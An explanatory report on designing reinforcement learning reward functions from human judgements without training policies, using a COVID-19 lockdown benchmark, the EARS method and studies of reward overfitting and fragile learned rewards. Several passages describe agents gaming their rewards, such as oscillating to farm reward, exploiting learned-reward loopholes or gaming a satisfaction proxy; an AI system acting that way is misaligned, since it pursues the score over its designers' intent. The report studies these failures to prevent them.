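# Specifying reinforcement learning reward functions from human judgements without policy rollouts

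## Rewards, returns and what "without rollouts" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores. When the agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change and it receives a score. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total score over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go and chess, cool data centres and tune language models. In each case, somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the scores. This is hard to do well because the agent learns to do whatever the rule scores highly, including things its author did not anticipate.

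The common remedy is to train an agent, watch what it does and correct the rule. A smaller line of work tries to get the rule right before running any agent, using what the people concerned say they prefer. Two papers are central to this work. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure that a non-expert could follow. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models for much of the work and tests the result.

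### Setting lockdown levels for 192 days

In one example problem, a city government sets its COVID-19 restrictions at one of five stages, from 0 (open) to 4 (strictest). Each day it can go up one stage, go down one or stay put. It sees noisy test results and hospital counts, but not the true number of infections. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) built a simulator of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) turned it into a benchmark for studying faulty rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use that benchmark with 192 daily steps, a bit over six months.

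A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each situation, for instance "go up a stage if positive tests have risen all week, otherwise stay". A rollout consists of running a policy, in a real city or a simulator, and recording what happens. The record, called a trajectory, contains each day's situation, the action taken and the situation that followed. One policy can produce many trajectories because who infects whom is partly luck.

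The reward function gives each step of a trajectory a number. One of the two that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for this task, which they label r2, is:

> r2 = −10 × (fraction of the population critically ill) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (stages moved since the previous step)

Every term is a penalty, so the best possible score is zero. The exponent penalizes strict stages disproportionately, so a day at stage 4 incurs nearly three times the penalty of a day at stage 2. The last term discourages switching back and forth between stages.

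A reinforcement learning algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory. Here are two plans, with the number of critically ill people held constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Stage 2 throughout, 0.2% critically ill | Stage 0 throughout, 0.6% critically ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness, per step | −0.020 | −0.060 |
| Restrictions, per step | −0.035 | 0 |
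| Changes of stage | 0 | 0 |
| Return over 192 steps | −10.6 | −11.5 |

So r2 ranks the moderate lockdown above the open city, though not by much. If the open city had 0.55% critically ill instead of 0.6%, the order would flip. (In the town of 1,000 people that Kompella and colleagues simulate by default, 0.2% is two people and 0.6% is six.)

The weights set how the terms trade off against each other. Having one more percentage point of the population critically ill for a day lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as a day at stage 4 or five one-stage moves. Whether these trade-offs are reasonable is a question of values that epidemiology can't settle. Kompella and colleagues, whose reward already had the restriction and change terms, call their mapping from stages to costs arbitrary and say that real policy makers would put in real economic costs. Pan and colleagues used a reward of r2's form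 as their example of a wrong reward for this task, because it leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the later experiments, r2 stands in for a stakeholder's wishes, which a method then tries to recover. A high score for recovering r2 therefore doesn't mean that anyone would want a city run that way.

People easily confuse reward with return. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an observation study of expert practitioners, who typically judged how good each action was in each situation. This led them to specify the wrong task, because the algorithm optimises the sum of the rewards. Brad Knox, a co-author of both 2026 papers, gives a toy example in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, in which an agent in a grid of cells should reach a goal quickly. Suppose a designer judges each move on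 its own and gives a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for every other move. The return then counts the moves towards the goal, and the agent can make more of those by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving.

The return can also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use γ = 1, which means no discounting. Changing γ can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward weights stay the same. Suppose the open city has 0.1% critically ill for the first 96 days and 1.1% for the last 96. Without discounting, its return is −11.5, the same as for a steady 0.6%, and the moderate lockdown still scores higher. With γ = 0.99, the late wave counts for so little that the open city scores −3.2 against −4.7 for the lockdown.

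### Alignment as an ordering

A stakeholder is a person whose judgement of outcomes the reward function should express: here, say, the city's health officer. Looking at two trajectories, she can say which she would rather have. The reward function also ranks them, by return. The natural definition of an aligned reward function is that the two rankings agree. For trajectories A and B that begin from the same situation:

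> she likes A at least as much as B exactly when return(A) ≥ return(B)

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that one pair of trajectories that a person and the reward function rank differently is enough to expose a flaw in the reward function. A single disagreement doesn't show how bad the flaw is.

The definition has to cover gambles over trajectories as well as outcomes that are certain, because an agent chooses actions whose results are uncertain. The algorithm compares those actions by expected return, the average return weighted by probability. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) states the definition with expected returns in place of returns and illustrates it with a car. A successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which is the order most people would choose. A drive with a 90%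 chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Knox's slides use the same numbers and mark the result as a mismatch with the human's ordering.

The lockdown example has the same problem. Suppose that staying open carries a 60% chance that only 0.2% of people are critically ill throughout and a 40% chance that 1% are. The two outcomes return −3.8 and −19.2, so the expected return is about −10.0, and r2 ranks this gamble above the certain −10.6 of the moderate lockdown. A cautious health officer might refuse the gamble, yet her ranking of the certain outcomes could still match r2's (open with 0.2% ill is best, then the moderate lockdown, then open with 1% ill). Raising the illness weight from 10 to 12 keeps that order but lowers the gamble's expected return to −12.0, below the moderate lockdown's −11.4.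 Her answers about gambles can therefore distinguish between two sets of weights that fit her answers about these certain outcomes equally well.

All of this assumes that the stakeholder has an ordering to match, an assumption that Knox's slides state explicitly. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if she judges gambles by something other than a weighted average, such as the worst case, no reward function of this kind can match her judgements perfectly.

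Alignment concerns only the order, so the overall scale of a reward function doesn't affect it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every return, and every expected return, by c, so their order stays the same. For example, multiplying r2 by 100 gives −1,063 and −1,152 for the two plans, and the lockdown still ranks higher. A negative c would reverse the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues prove the general result for expected returns. Shi and Knox use it to simplify their task by treating the weights as a direction rather than a list of magnitudes, so they have only two numbers to find for a reward with three weights.

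Adding a constant to every reward can change which policies are best. In the lockdown task every trajectory has 192 steps, so adding 1 per step adds 192 to every return and their order stays the same. In the grid, where a natural reward is −1 per step until the goal, adding 1 makes every step worth zero, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal. According to Knox's slides, for the best policies to stay the same under such a shift, all possible trajectories from each situation must have the same length.

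### How people usually arrive at a reward function

Designers usually write reward functions by trial and error. Knox breaks the process into four steps: write down a candidate problem with its reward function, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy, and, if the policy isn't right, edit the reward and repeat. He and his colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. In the lockdown task, a designer might start with something like r2, train a policy, and find that it keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this behavior for a reward without political cost. It is hard to foresee from reading the formula, because nothing in the formula rewards strictness. The designer would then add a penalty for tightening restrictions while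 few people are infected. The other benchmark reward for this task, r1, is r2 plus such a penalty.

The other two routes replace the designer's edits with other people's comparisons. In the online version, usually known as online reinforcement learning from human feedback, the comparisons arrive while the agent is learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, run three processes side by side:

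1. The current policy acts in the environment, and a standard algorithm improves it against the current estimate of the reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories, one to two seconds long in their experiments, and a person marks which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. A neural network refits the reward estimate to all the answers so far, on the assumption that people choose the clip with the higher total reward more often but not always.

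The new estimate then goes back to the first process. For simulated robots and Atari games, this loop took between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time per task. For the lockdown task, the health officer would have to view two stretches of simulated epidemic at a time, repeatedly, as the policy changes. The first policy in such a loop is typically random, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) notes for its own version. Running a random policy is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a real city.

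The loop has one advantage that methods without rollouts lack. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback online prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When the policy finds a loophole, the resulting behaviour appears in the clips and a person can rate it poorly. Their rewards were neural networks reading raw observations, which left room for a great many loopholes. It isn't obvious how far the finding applies to a reward with three or four weights, but it probably applies to some extent.

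The offline version uses runs that already exist. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) starts from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The system finds the pair of snippets on which its current candidate rewards disagree most, shows the pair to a person, refits the rewards to that person's preference and repeats. It then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning, using only the same recordings. The recordings need not show the behaviour that people want. From clips of a simulated robot moving between random points of a maze, the system learned to circle the whole maze counter-clockwise, although no single clip showed a full circuit.

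Shin and colleagues also found that on many standard offline benchmarks, replacing all the true rewards with zeros or a constant produced policies about as good as the real rewards did, or better. A good policy on those tasks is therefore evidence of good recordings, but only weak evidence of a good reward.

### Three things "without rollouts" can mean

Authors who say they avoid rollouts, or avoid interacting with the environment, may mean any of three things.

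The offline approach uses recorded runs of earlier policies in the environment and no new runs. For the lockdown task, the records might be the histories of cities that tried different restrictions in 2020. The health officer can compare only what actually happened.

A method can use a model of the environment to compose its questions without making new runs. The model predicts what follows from a sequence of actions, such as what six weeks at stage 3 followed by a reopening would do to the hospitals. Shin and colleagues distinguish earlier work of this type, which synthesises its comparisons with a model, from both their own use of recordings and the online loop. Writing the questions doesn't require training a policy and watching it. But the model has to come from data or from people who understand the system well, and its mistakes end up in the questions.

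The questions can also be written without any environment data, whether from logs or a model. This is possible because a reward function like r2 evaluates a trajectory using only a few totals: the summed fraction of critically ill people, the summed severity of restrictions and the number of stage changes. Anyone can write down two sets of totals and ask which is better. Shi and Knox construct their pairs from scratch and liken them to "would you rather" questions. In the system of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, language models use a description of the task and of the variables the agent can observe to propose the quantities to total and a plausible range for each. The program then draws what the paper calls imagined trajectories from those ranges. The method therefore uses knowledge about the environment but no samples from it.

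The two lockdown plans in the table are also imagined trajectories. An epidemiologist could fairly object that the share of people critically ill in an unrestricted epidemic wouldn't stay at 0.6% for half a year. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that many of their imagined trajectories may be physically implausible, but argue that preferences over them still provide information about the weights. They leave open whether real stakeholders can reason sensibly about such cases.

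The rest of this report is mainly about building a reward with no environment data, and it discusses models and recordings where they help repair the weaknesses of that approach. The approach avoids rollouts only in making the reward function. That function scores behaviour but doesn't choose actions, so someone must still train a policy on it, in a simulator, in the real environment or from recorded data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't take that step. They evaluate their rewards by how well the rewards rank recorded trajectories, partly because training any policy in these environments is expensive, and they say they are concerned with aligned reward functions rather than with ones that can train policies.

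## What is gained by leaving rollouts out

The simplest argument for designing rewards without rollouts is that it saves the resources needed to train policies. A designer who works by trial and error has to train another policy after every change to the reward. The same resource demands kept Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues from training policies on their rewards.

Training agents to compare reward functions can take a long time even on toy problems. With a simple learning algorithm, Booth and colleagues could compare 5,196 candidate reward functions on a small grid, training ten agents on each. With algorithms that use neural networks, training a single agent took 3 to 11 minutes. The same comparison, run one agent after another, would have taken 108 to 397 days per algorithm, so they cut the list to 107 candidates.

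Outside a simulator, rollouts happen in real time. The robot experiments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* repeat the online loop 50 times. If a city ran 50 rounds with one real 192-day lockdown trajectory in each, this would take about 26 years.

Slow training can also increase the number of questions people have to answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when each new policy takes a long time to train, designers ask for comparisons in large batches so that they can train fewer policies. They then can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose the later ones. With made-up trajectories, they can base each question on the previous answer. Shi and Knox construct each question so that either answer rules out about half of the remaining candidate weights, which gives them an upper bound on the number of questions. A fixed set of recordings may not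 contain a pair of trajectories that splits the weights this evenly.

Leaving out rollouts saves computing, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no sign that it creates extra work for the people answering, as it could if made-up trajectories were less informative than real ones. Their method needed far fewer comparisons than one that learned a reward from recorded trajectories, and it usually matched or beat another that only learned to rank them. But both of those methods fitted neural networks, while theirs fitted a handful of weights, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

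Leaving rollouts out saves less time when a policy trains in minutes, because a designer can then try several rewards in an afternoon. But building the simulator also takes effort, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that an accurate one often requires a lot of real-world data.

### Bad trajectories are informative and dangerous

Learning how much the health officer minds critical illness compared with restrictions requires asking her about outcomes with a lot of critical illness. If the questions must come from real trajectories, a city's hospitals have to fill up before anyone can ask her. Insulin dosing, another task in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, has the same difficulty. Learning how a doctor weighs dangerous blood sugar levels against the cost of treatment would require patients who had reached those levels.

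Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that preference learning needs varied trajectories, including poor ones, and that collecting many poor ones is unacceptable in many real settings. This also applies to offline preference learning, since somebody had to produce the recordings. A question can describe a made-up trajectory in which 5% of the population is critically ill without anyone having to become ill.

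An accurate simulator also removes the danger of rollouts, because a policy tried in a simulated epidemic can't hurt anyone. All three tasks on which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test their method have simulators, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the one for insulin. So the experiments only simulate settings where rollouts would be dangerous.

The designer must also still train a policy on the finished reward. If the policy trains in the real environment, it will produce bad trajectories while it learns, so the danger is only postponed. If it trains in a good simulator, the designer could have used that simulator to specify the reward too, if the budget allowed. The safety argument seems strongest when the policy will learn from existing records. Doctors and city governments try to avoid disasters, so their records contain few of them, and questions about hypothetical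 cases can cover the missing outcomes.

### Rewards that suit one training set-up

A designer who keeps editing the reward function until the trained policy looks right has tuned it to the algorithm and settings she used, and perhaps to one version of the task. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well only on its training data. The trial-and-error design that can lead to it is nearly universal. Besides the 92% of surveyed experts who had worked this way, Knox reports that he and his co-authors learned by email how the reward functions in eight papers on autonomous driving were designed, and all eight were designed by trial and error.

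Booth and colleagues measured the effect with a task called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small walled grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. The score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward function that matches the score gives 1 for the two combinations without hunger and 0 for the other two.

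They ranked reward functions by the total score agents collected during training, changed one part of the set-up, and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
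| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the five other pairs tested | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

(PPO and A2C are two of the neural-network algorithms. The other pairs also involve a third, DDQN, and the simpler Q-learning.)

The discount rows are weaker evidence than they look. Discounting affects which policy is best, so some of those rewards may describe a different task at 0.5 than at 0.99. Most of the 5,196 rewards are also arbitrary combinations that no designer would pick. The algorithm rows are better evidence because experts wrote those 107 rewards by hand, and the best policy under each one is the right one, at least when food and water are close together. One of them averaged a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. With PPO and A2C, the best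 reward was the plain score, without any of the experts' additions.

The experts' rewards came from an observation study. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. They offered a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Participants tried about four rewards each. All but one added hints to the reward, such as credit for not being thirsty, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

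Of the 30 participants, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for the easier layouts. Of those 22, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward the participant had tried and dropped scored over 20,000 more than the submitted one across 5,000 training episodes. That is a small margin, equal to four steps without hunger per 200-step episode. With DDQN, a reward that Participant 20 had rejected scored 138,092, or about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the submitted reward scored 1,031, or about one such step every five episodes.

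Some of the 68% is probably due to chance. An hour allows only a few training runs, whose results vary randomly, so a participant could drop a good reward after one unlucky run. The consequence for a designer is much the same, because her trials were still a poor guide to how the reward would perform elsewhere.

It was also common for the best policy under a submitted reward to fall short of the best possible score. Booth and colleagues computed each reward's best policy directly, so the learning algorithm could not affect the result. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, but 53% failed when food and water were as far apart as possible. Participant 23, for example, gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. In the small version of the grid, the shortest route from water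 to food takes three steps and the longest takes nine. The chance of completing the route without becoming thirsty is about 73% for three steps and 39% for nine. On the longest route, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry and collect 0.5 per step rather than make the trip.

Leaving out rollouts prevents overfitting to an algorithm, since no algorithm runs while the designer is choosing the reward. It doesn't automatically prevent the second failure, because a designer could write down participant 23's four numbers without training anything. Many participants arrived at such numbers by rating each situation on its own. Comparing totals makes the error easier to catch, because a person who knows that the aim is to avoid hunger would prefer 60 steps without hunger to 200 steps without thirst, wherever the food is.

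Designers can also reduce both problems while keeping their rollouts. They can try each candidate reward with several algorithms and in several layouts, which is how Booth and colleagues found the failures. The paper recommends defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that helps the algorithm learn. Knox's slides give similar advice and suggest plotting the returns from both during training, so that the designer can see if the second keeps rising while the first doesn't. A reward built from judgements can serve as the first. It may still need the second, because a correct reward can be slow to learn from, and comparisons of outcomes contain no information about learning speed.

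These results all come from one small grid task with a known correct score, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages may well differ for insulin or traffic tasks.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

Researchers usually judge online preference learning by how well the policy trained alongside the reward behaves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, Lev McKinney, Yawen Duan and colleagues test whether the reward works without that policy. They freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score the new policy by the true reward. They call the original policy the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison, and the new one the relearner.

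Their main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that should run forward without wasting effort. In every run, a program that knew the true reward answered 2,000 comparisons, with occasional errors. The runs differed in how long the sampler trained between rounds of questions, with totals ranging from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, the team did ten runs and trained five relearners per run.

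More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect this was because of the clips used for comparison. A well-trained sampler behaves well almost all the time, so nearly all the comparisons in the 8-million-step data were between two good clips. The 1-million-step data covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. A new policy starts out behaving badly, and a reward trained on very little bad behaviour guides it poorly. If that's right, it also supports the premise of the safety argument, that preference learning needs bad trajectories.

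A second experiment shows the mechanism more directly, using a 20-by-20 grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The true reward favours staying in one of the rooms. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the other room, and the neural network sometimes arbitrarily assigned high rewards to places in it. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. When the team averaged five networks instead of using one, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. In a third, simpler grid, training the samplers for longer made no clear difference to the relearners, so the HalfCheetah result doesn't hold in general.

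The failures matter only to someone who wants to reuse the reward, for instance with a better algorithm. Someone who needs one policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward, as the paper says.

At least one later study ran a test of this kind. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained reward networks to predict what happens next in the environment as well as which clip people prefer. They then froze the rewards and trained new policies on two simulated walking tasks, with mixed results.

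*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that, in the usual procedure for language models, the reward model must be completely relearned once the policy changes. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the scores that best fit people's comparisons depend on which answers they compared. A changed policy produces different answers, so the old scores may no longer be the best fit. This argument is theoretical and not based on a relearning experiment.

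A reward with three or four weights on measured outcomes should be much less fragile. It can't assign a high value to one corner of a room by accident, because the same weights apply everywhere. The designer can also include as many bad outcomes as they like in the made-up questions. Much of this benefit comes from the reward's simple form, though, so a designer could also get that part by fitting the same few weights to real trajectories.

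Even then, the learned reward depends somewhat on the questions. Suppose the health officer minds a rise in critical illness from 4% to 5% far more than a rise from 0% to 1%. No single illness weight can represent that, so the weight that best fits her answers will be higher if the questions range up to 5% than if they stop at 1%. Neither of the two central papers applies the relearning test to its own kind of reward, and Shi and Knox present their method without any experiments.

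## Choosing the outcomes and turning them into reward features

Someone has to list the outcomes, such as illness and restrictions, before asking the health officer how she weighs them against each other. Fitting the weights later only changes the balance between the listed outcomes. If she also cares about missed schooling and nobody lists it, no set of weights will make the reward respond to it.

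Shi and Knox describe how a person could make the list by hand, starting from a written task description. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two language models instead.

### From objectives to measurements

The manual procedure starts with a list of everything the task should achieve. The designer asks why each entry matters, writes down the answer, and then asks why that answer matters. She stops when the remaining entries matter for their own sake and together cover the original list. Shi and Knox take the idea from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who advised people to work out what they value before looking at their options.

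In the driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" are ways to save money. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become fewer collisions and less discomfort for passengers. Because the list of outcomes includes time instead of construction, the car can drive past roadworks when that is quicker.

For the lockdown task, the health officer might start with "keep case numbers down", "avoid strict lockdowns" and "don't keep changing the rules". Case numbers matter because some infected people become critically ill, so she can list critical illness instead. Strict lockdowns matter because people lose income, miss school and can't see their families, so she can replace that entry with those three outcomes. Changing the rules makes it hard for people to plan, and she may not find a more basic reason than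 that.

Knox gives the same advice in his slides: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Researchers often don't follow it. He and his colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and found that 13 rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or keeping further from other cars. One paper gave the car half a point for overtaking.

His grid example shows the risk of rewarding a method. Suppose the reward is 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. The best policy is then to go straight to the goal, as intended. But the designer has written the route into the reward, so the reward is wrong if somebody moves the goal or if she misjudged which moves lead there. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal stays correct in both cases.

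A program can't compute "passenger discomfort", so Shi and Knox replace each objective with one or more measurable stand-ins, which they call outcome variables. Time becomes the trip's duration in seconds, and cost becomes dollars. For discomfort they suggest a passenger satisfaction score, and for collisions the peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). The collision measure seems inadequate on its own, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score worse than one that slowly scrapes along a parked van. Counting collisions would be better wherever the car can detect them.

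They also list remedies for common difficulties. If no stand-in exists, the designer breaks the objective into more concrete parts. If she can't observe the stand-in during training, she uses something earlier in the causal chain. If the agent could game it, she adds more stand-ins, so that gaming all of them at once would require behaving roughly as intended.

Adding proxies for an outcome helps less when they are combined in a weighted sum, because the agent can raise the total by gaming only one of them. Suppose comfort is the sum of a survey score and a smoothness score, and the car learns to request ratings only after good rides. A large enough gain in the survey score then makes up for rough driving. Capping each score, or using the lower of the two as a single feature, would limit this effect.

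Each outcome variable also needs a version that the program can compute at every step and that adds up to the right total, as Knox points out. Duration is easy, since each step adds one. Peak acceleration is harder because adding up the accelerations doesn't give the peak. One solution is to store the highest value so far and add only the increase whenever a step exceeds it. If the car's accelerations are 2, 5, 3 and 6, the amounts added are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which sum to the peak of 6.

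### Picking the cheapest set

This procedure can produce more outcome variables than anyone wants to measure or ask about, and many of them overlap. Shi and Knox therefore draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and give each quantity a score that can reflect how hard it is to measure or how poor its data are. The designer marks the outcomes that the reward must account for and looks for the selection that covers them with the lowest total score.

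A selection covers a quantity if it includes that quantity, or if the quantity has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of those causes. The reasoning is that someone who knows all the causes of an effect doesn't need to measure the effect too.

Here is a small graph for the lockdown task, with invented costs. The outcomes to cover are critical illness and lost income.

| Quantity | Direct causes | Cost |
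| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectiousness of the virus | none | 6 |
| Restriction stage | none | 1 |
| Infections | infectiousness, stage | 5 |
| Critical illness | infections | 3 |
| Lost income | stage | 4 |

Three chains of causes lead to the outcomes:

- infectiousness → infections → critical illness
- stage → infections → critical illness
- stage → lost income

A selection covers both outcomes exactly when it includes at least one quantity from every chain. If it leaves an outcome uncovered, it also leaves one of that outcome's causes uncovered, then one of that cause's causes, and so on up a whole chain with nothing selected on it. Conversely, if nothing on a chain is selected, the quantity at the top is uncovered, so the next one down is too, and so on down to the outcome.

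Five selections do this without including anything superfluous:

| Selection | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Stage, critical illness | 4 |
| Stage, infections | 6 |
| Stage, infectiousness | 7 |
| Lost income, critical illness | 7 |
| Lost income, infections | 9 |

The set of outcomes that takes the least work consists of the restriction stage and critical illness. These are also the main quantities in r2, the benchmark reward from the first section, which penalizes strict stages instead of measuring economic losses.

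Listing every selection becomes impractical for larger graphs, since 30 quantities allow over a billion selections. Shi and Knox solve this by treating the graph as a network of pipes. Each quantity becomes a pipe whose capacity equals the quantity's cost, and the arrows become connections with unlimited capacity. Water enters at the quantities without causes and leaves at the outcomes. Stopping the water requires closing at least one pipe on every chain, so the lowest-cost selection is the lowest-cost set of pipes that stops the water, known as a minimum cut. By a standard theorem, the cost of this cut equals the largest possible flow, which fast algorithms can find.

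In the example, 3 units can flow from infectiousness through infections to critical illness, which fills the critical illness pipe. One more unit can flow from the stage to lost income, which fills the stage pipe. The total flow is 4, and the selection is critical illness and the stage, because their pipes are full.

The method needs a graph without loops, but real causes often form loops. For example, restrictions affect infections, and a city tightens restrictions when infections rise. Shi and Knox break a loop by fixing a period of time and keeping the arrow that starts from whichever quantity becomes measurable first. The method also needs a complete set of arrows and costs on a single scale. If a designer lacks these, Shi and Knox suggest starting with the outcomes themselves and replacing expensive ones with cheaper causes until the total cost fits the budget.

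### When a cause stands in for an outcome

Suppose a laboratory starts publishing daily estimates of the current variant's infectiousness, reducing the cost of that quantity from 6 to 2. The lowest-cost selection is now infectiousness and the restriction stage, with a total cost of 3. This selection covers critical illness under the definition because, in this graph, the two quantities determine infections, which in turn determine critical illness.

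A weighted sum of those two quantities would be a terrible reward, because no choice of weights would make the city respond to an outbreak. The city can't change how infectious the virus is, so that term adds the same amount whatever the city does, and only the weight on the stage affects which policy is best. If that weight is negative, the best policy is to stay at stage 0 through any epidemic, and if it is positive, the best policy is to go to stage 4 and stay there.

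The selection contains enough information to predict illness, but the prediction requires an epidemic model rather than a weighted sum. The definition of coverage ignores this difference. An upstream quantity can safely replace an outcome if the average outcome changes in proportion to it and the agent can't affect the outcome in any other way. The stage may roughly satisfy these conditions for lost income, as long as the city can't compensate businesses. Infections are a worse replacement for critical illness, because each additional infection does more harm once hospitals are full.

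If the city could also protect older people, it could reduce critical illness without reducing infections. Infections alone would then no longer account for critical illness, but a graph would show this only if it included the protection as a second cause.

Shi and Knox expect their framework to reduce reward hacking because its reward terms come from the stakeholder's objectives rather than from intermediate behaviour. Searching for a low-cost cover can undo this by choosing reward terms further up the graph, closer to the behaviour. A designer could prevent the worst cases by excluding anything the agent directly controls, unless the stakeholder cares about it for its own sake. In the example, that leaves critical illness and lost income, at a cost of 7 instead of 3. With so few outcomes, the designer could also skip the graph and measure them all.

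### Letting language models propose the features

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification, or EARS. Its first stage designs the reward features and its second fits their weights. In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder, or a group of them, and another plays a facilitator who guides the discussion. Both were instances of a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The input is a short description of the task and Python code describing the variables the agent observes. A person can add a description of what she wants.

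The conversation follows a fixed sequence of prompts:

1. The models propose objectives that people might have for the task.
2. They drop the objectives that the observed variables can't measure.
3. They write each remaining objective as a Python function that takes one step of a trajectory and returns a number.

The prompts ask for a "small set" of objectives without giving a number. The researchers left the models' randomness at its default setting so that the discussion would explore varied objectives. The models split each categorical quantity into several features that are each 0 or 1. If they treated the restriction stage this way, each stage could have its own weight, which would reproduce r2's curved penalty exactly.

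The models also guess a range for each feature's total. The stakeholder model gives a range for one step, and a separate model call converts it into a range for the whole trajectory, usually by multiplying by the number of steps. In the lockdown task, a share of the population between 0 and 1 would become a total between 0 and 192, although a steady 0.2% critically ill adds up to only 0.38. A feature that records a single event, such as a failure, stays between 0 and 1. These ranges determine which imagined trajectories can appear in the later questions, so a bad guess can make those trajectories absurd.

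EARS checks whether code can compute an objective, but it has no separate check for whether the objective is an end or a means. For the lockdown task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give as example objectives the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and the hospital capacity. Capacity is an odd term to include in a sum because, if the number of beds is constant, it adds the same amount to every trajectory. The number of patients without a bed would be more useful, but it requires a feature that combines patients and capacity.

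To measure how much the designed features help, the researchers also ran EARS without its first stage, using the observed variables directly as features. The lockdown task has 312 variables and the insulin task has 96. Both versions learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons. The researchers scored each version with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which compares the learned reward's ranking of recorded trajectories with the correct ranking. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

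With the designed features, the scores averaged 0.73 for r1 and 0.94 for r2 on the lockdown task, and 0.74 and 0.71 for the two insulin rewards. With the raw variables, the scores were no higher than 0.42 and 0.05 on the lockdown task, and were 0.44 and 0.07 on insulin. The designed features scored at least 0.3 higher in every case, though the comparison covers only two of the three tasks and averages three runs of each.

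Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the gap to how EARS chooses its questions. Each question is about the pair of imagined trajectories on which the candidate rewards disagree most. With hundreds of irrelevant variables, most of that disagreement is about things that don't matter to the stakeholder, so the answers provide little information.

Another likely cause is that a weighted sum of raw variables can't express some of these rewards. One of the insulin rewards penalizes blood sugar that is too high or too low, with a penalty of practically zero at 139 mg/dL, about 38 at 60 and about 10 at 218. A patient who alternates between 60 and 218 has the same average as one who stays at 139, so a weight on total blood sugar gives both patients the same reward, even though the first is in danger and the second is healthy. A designed feature can distinguish them because it can include the penalty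 curve.

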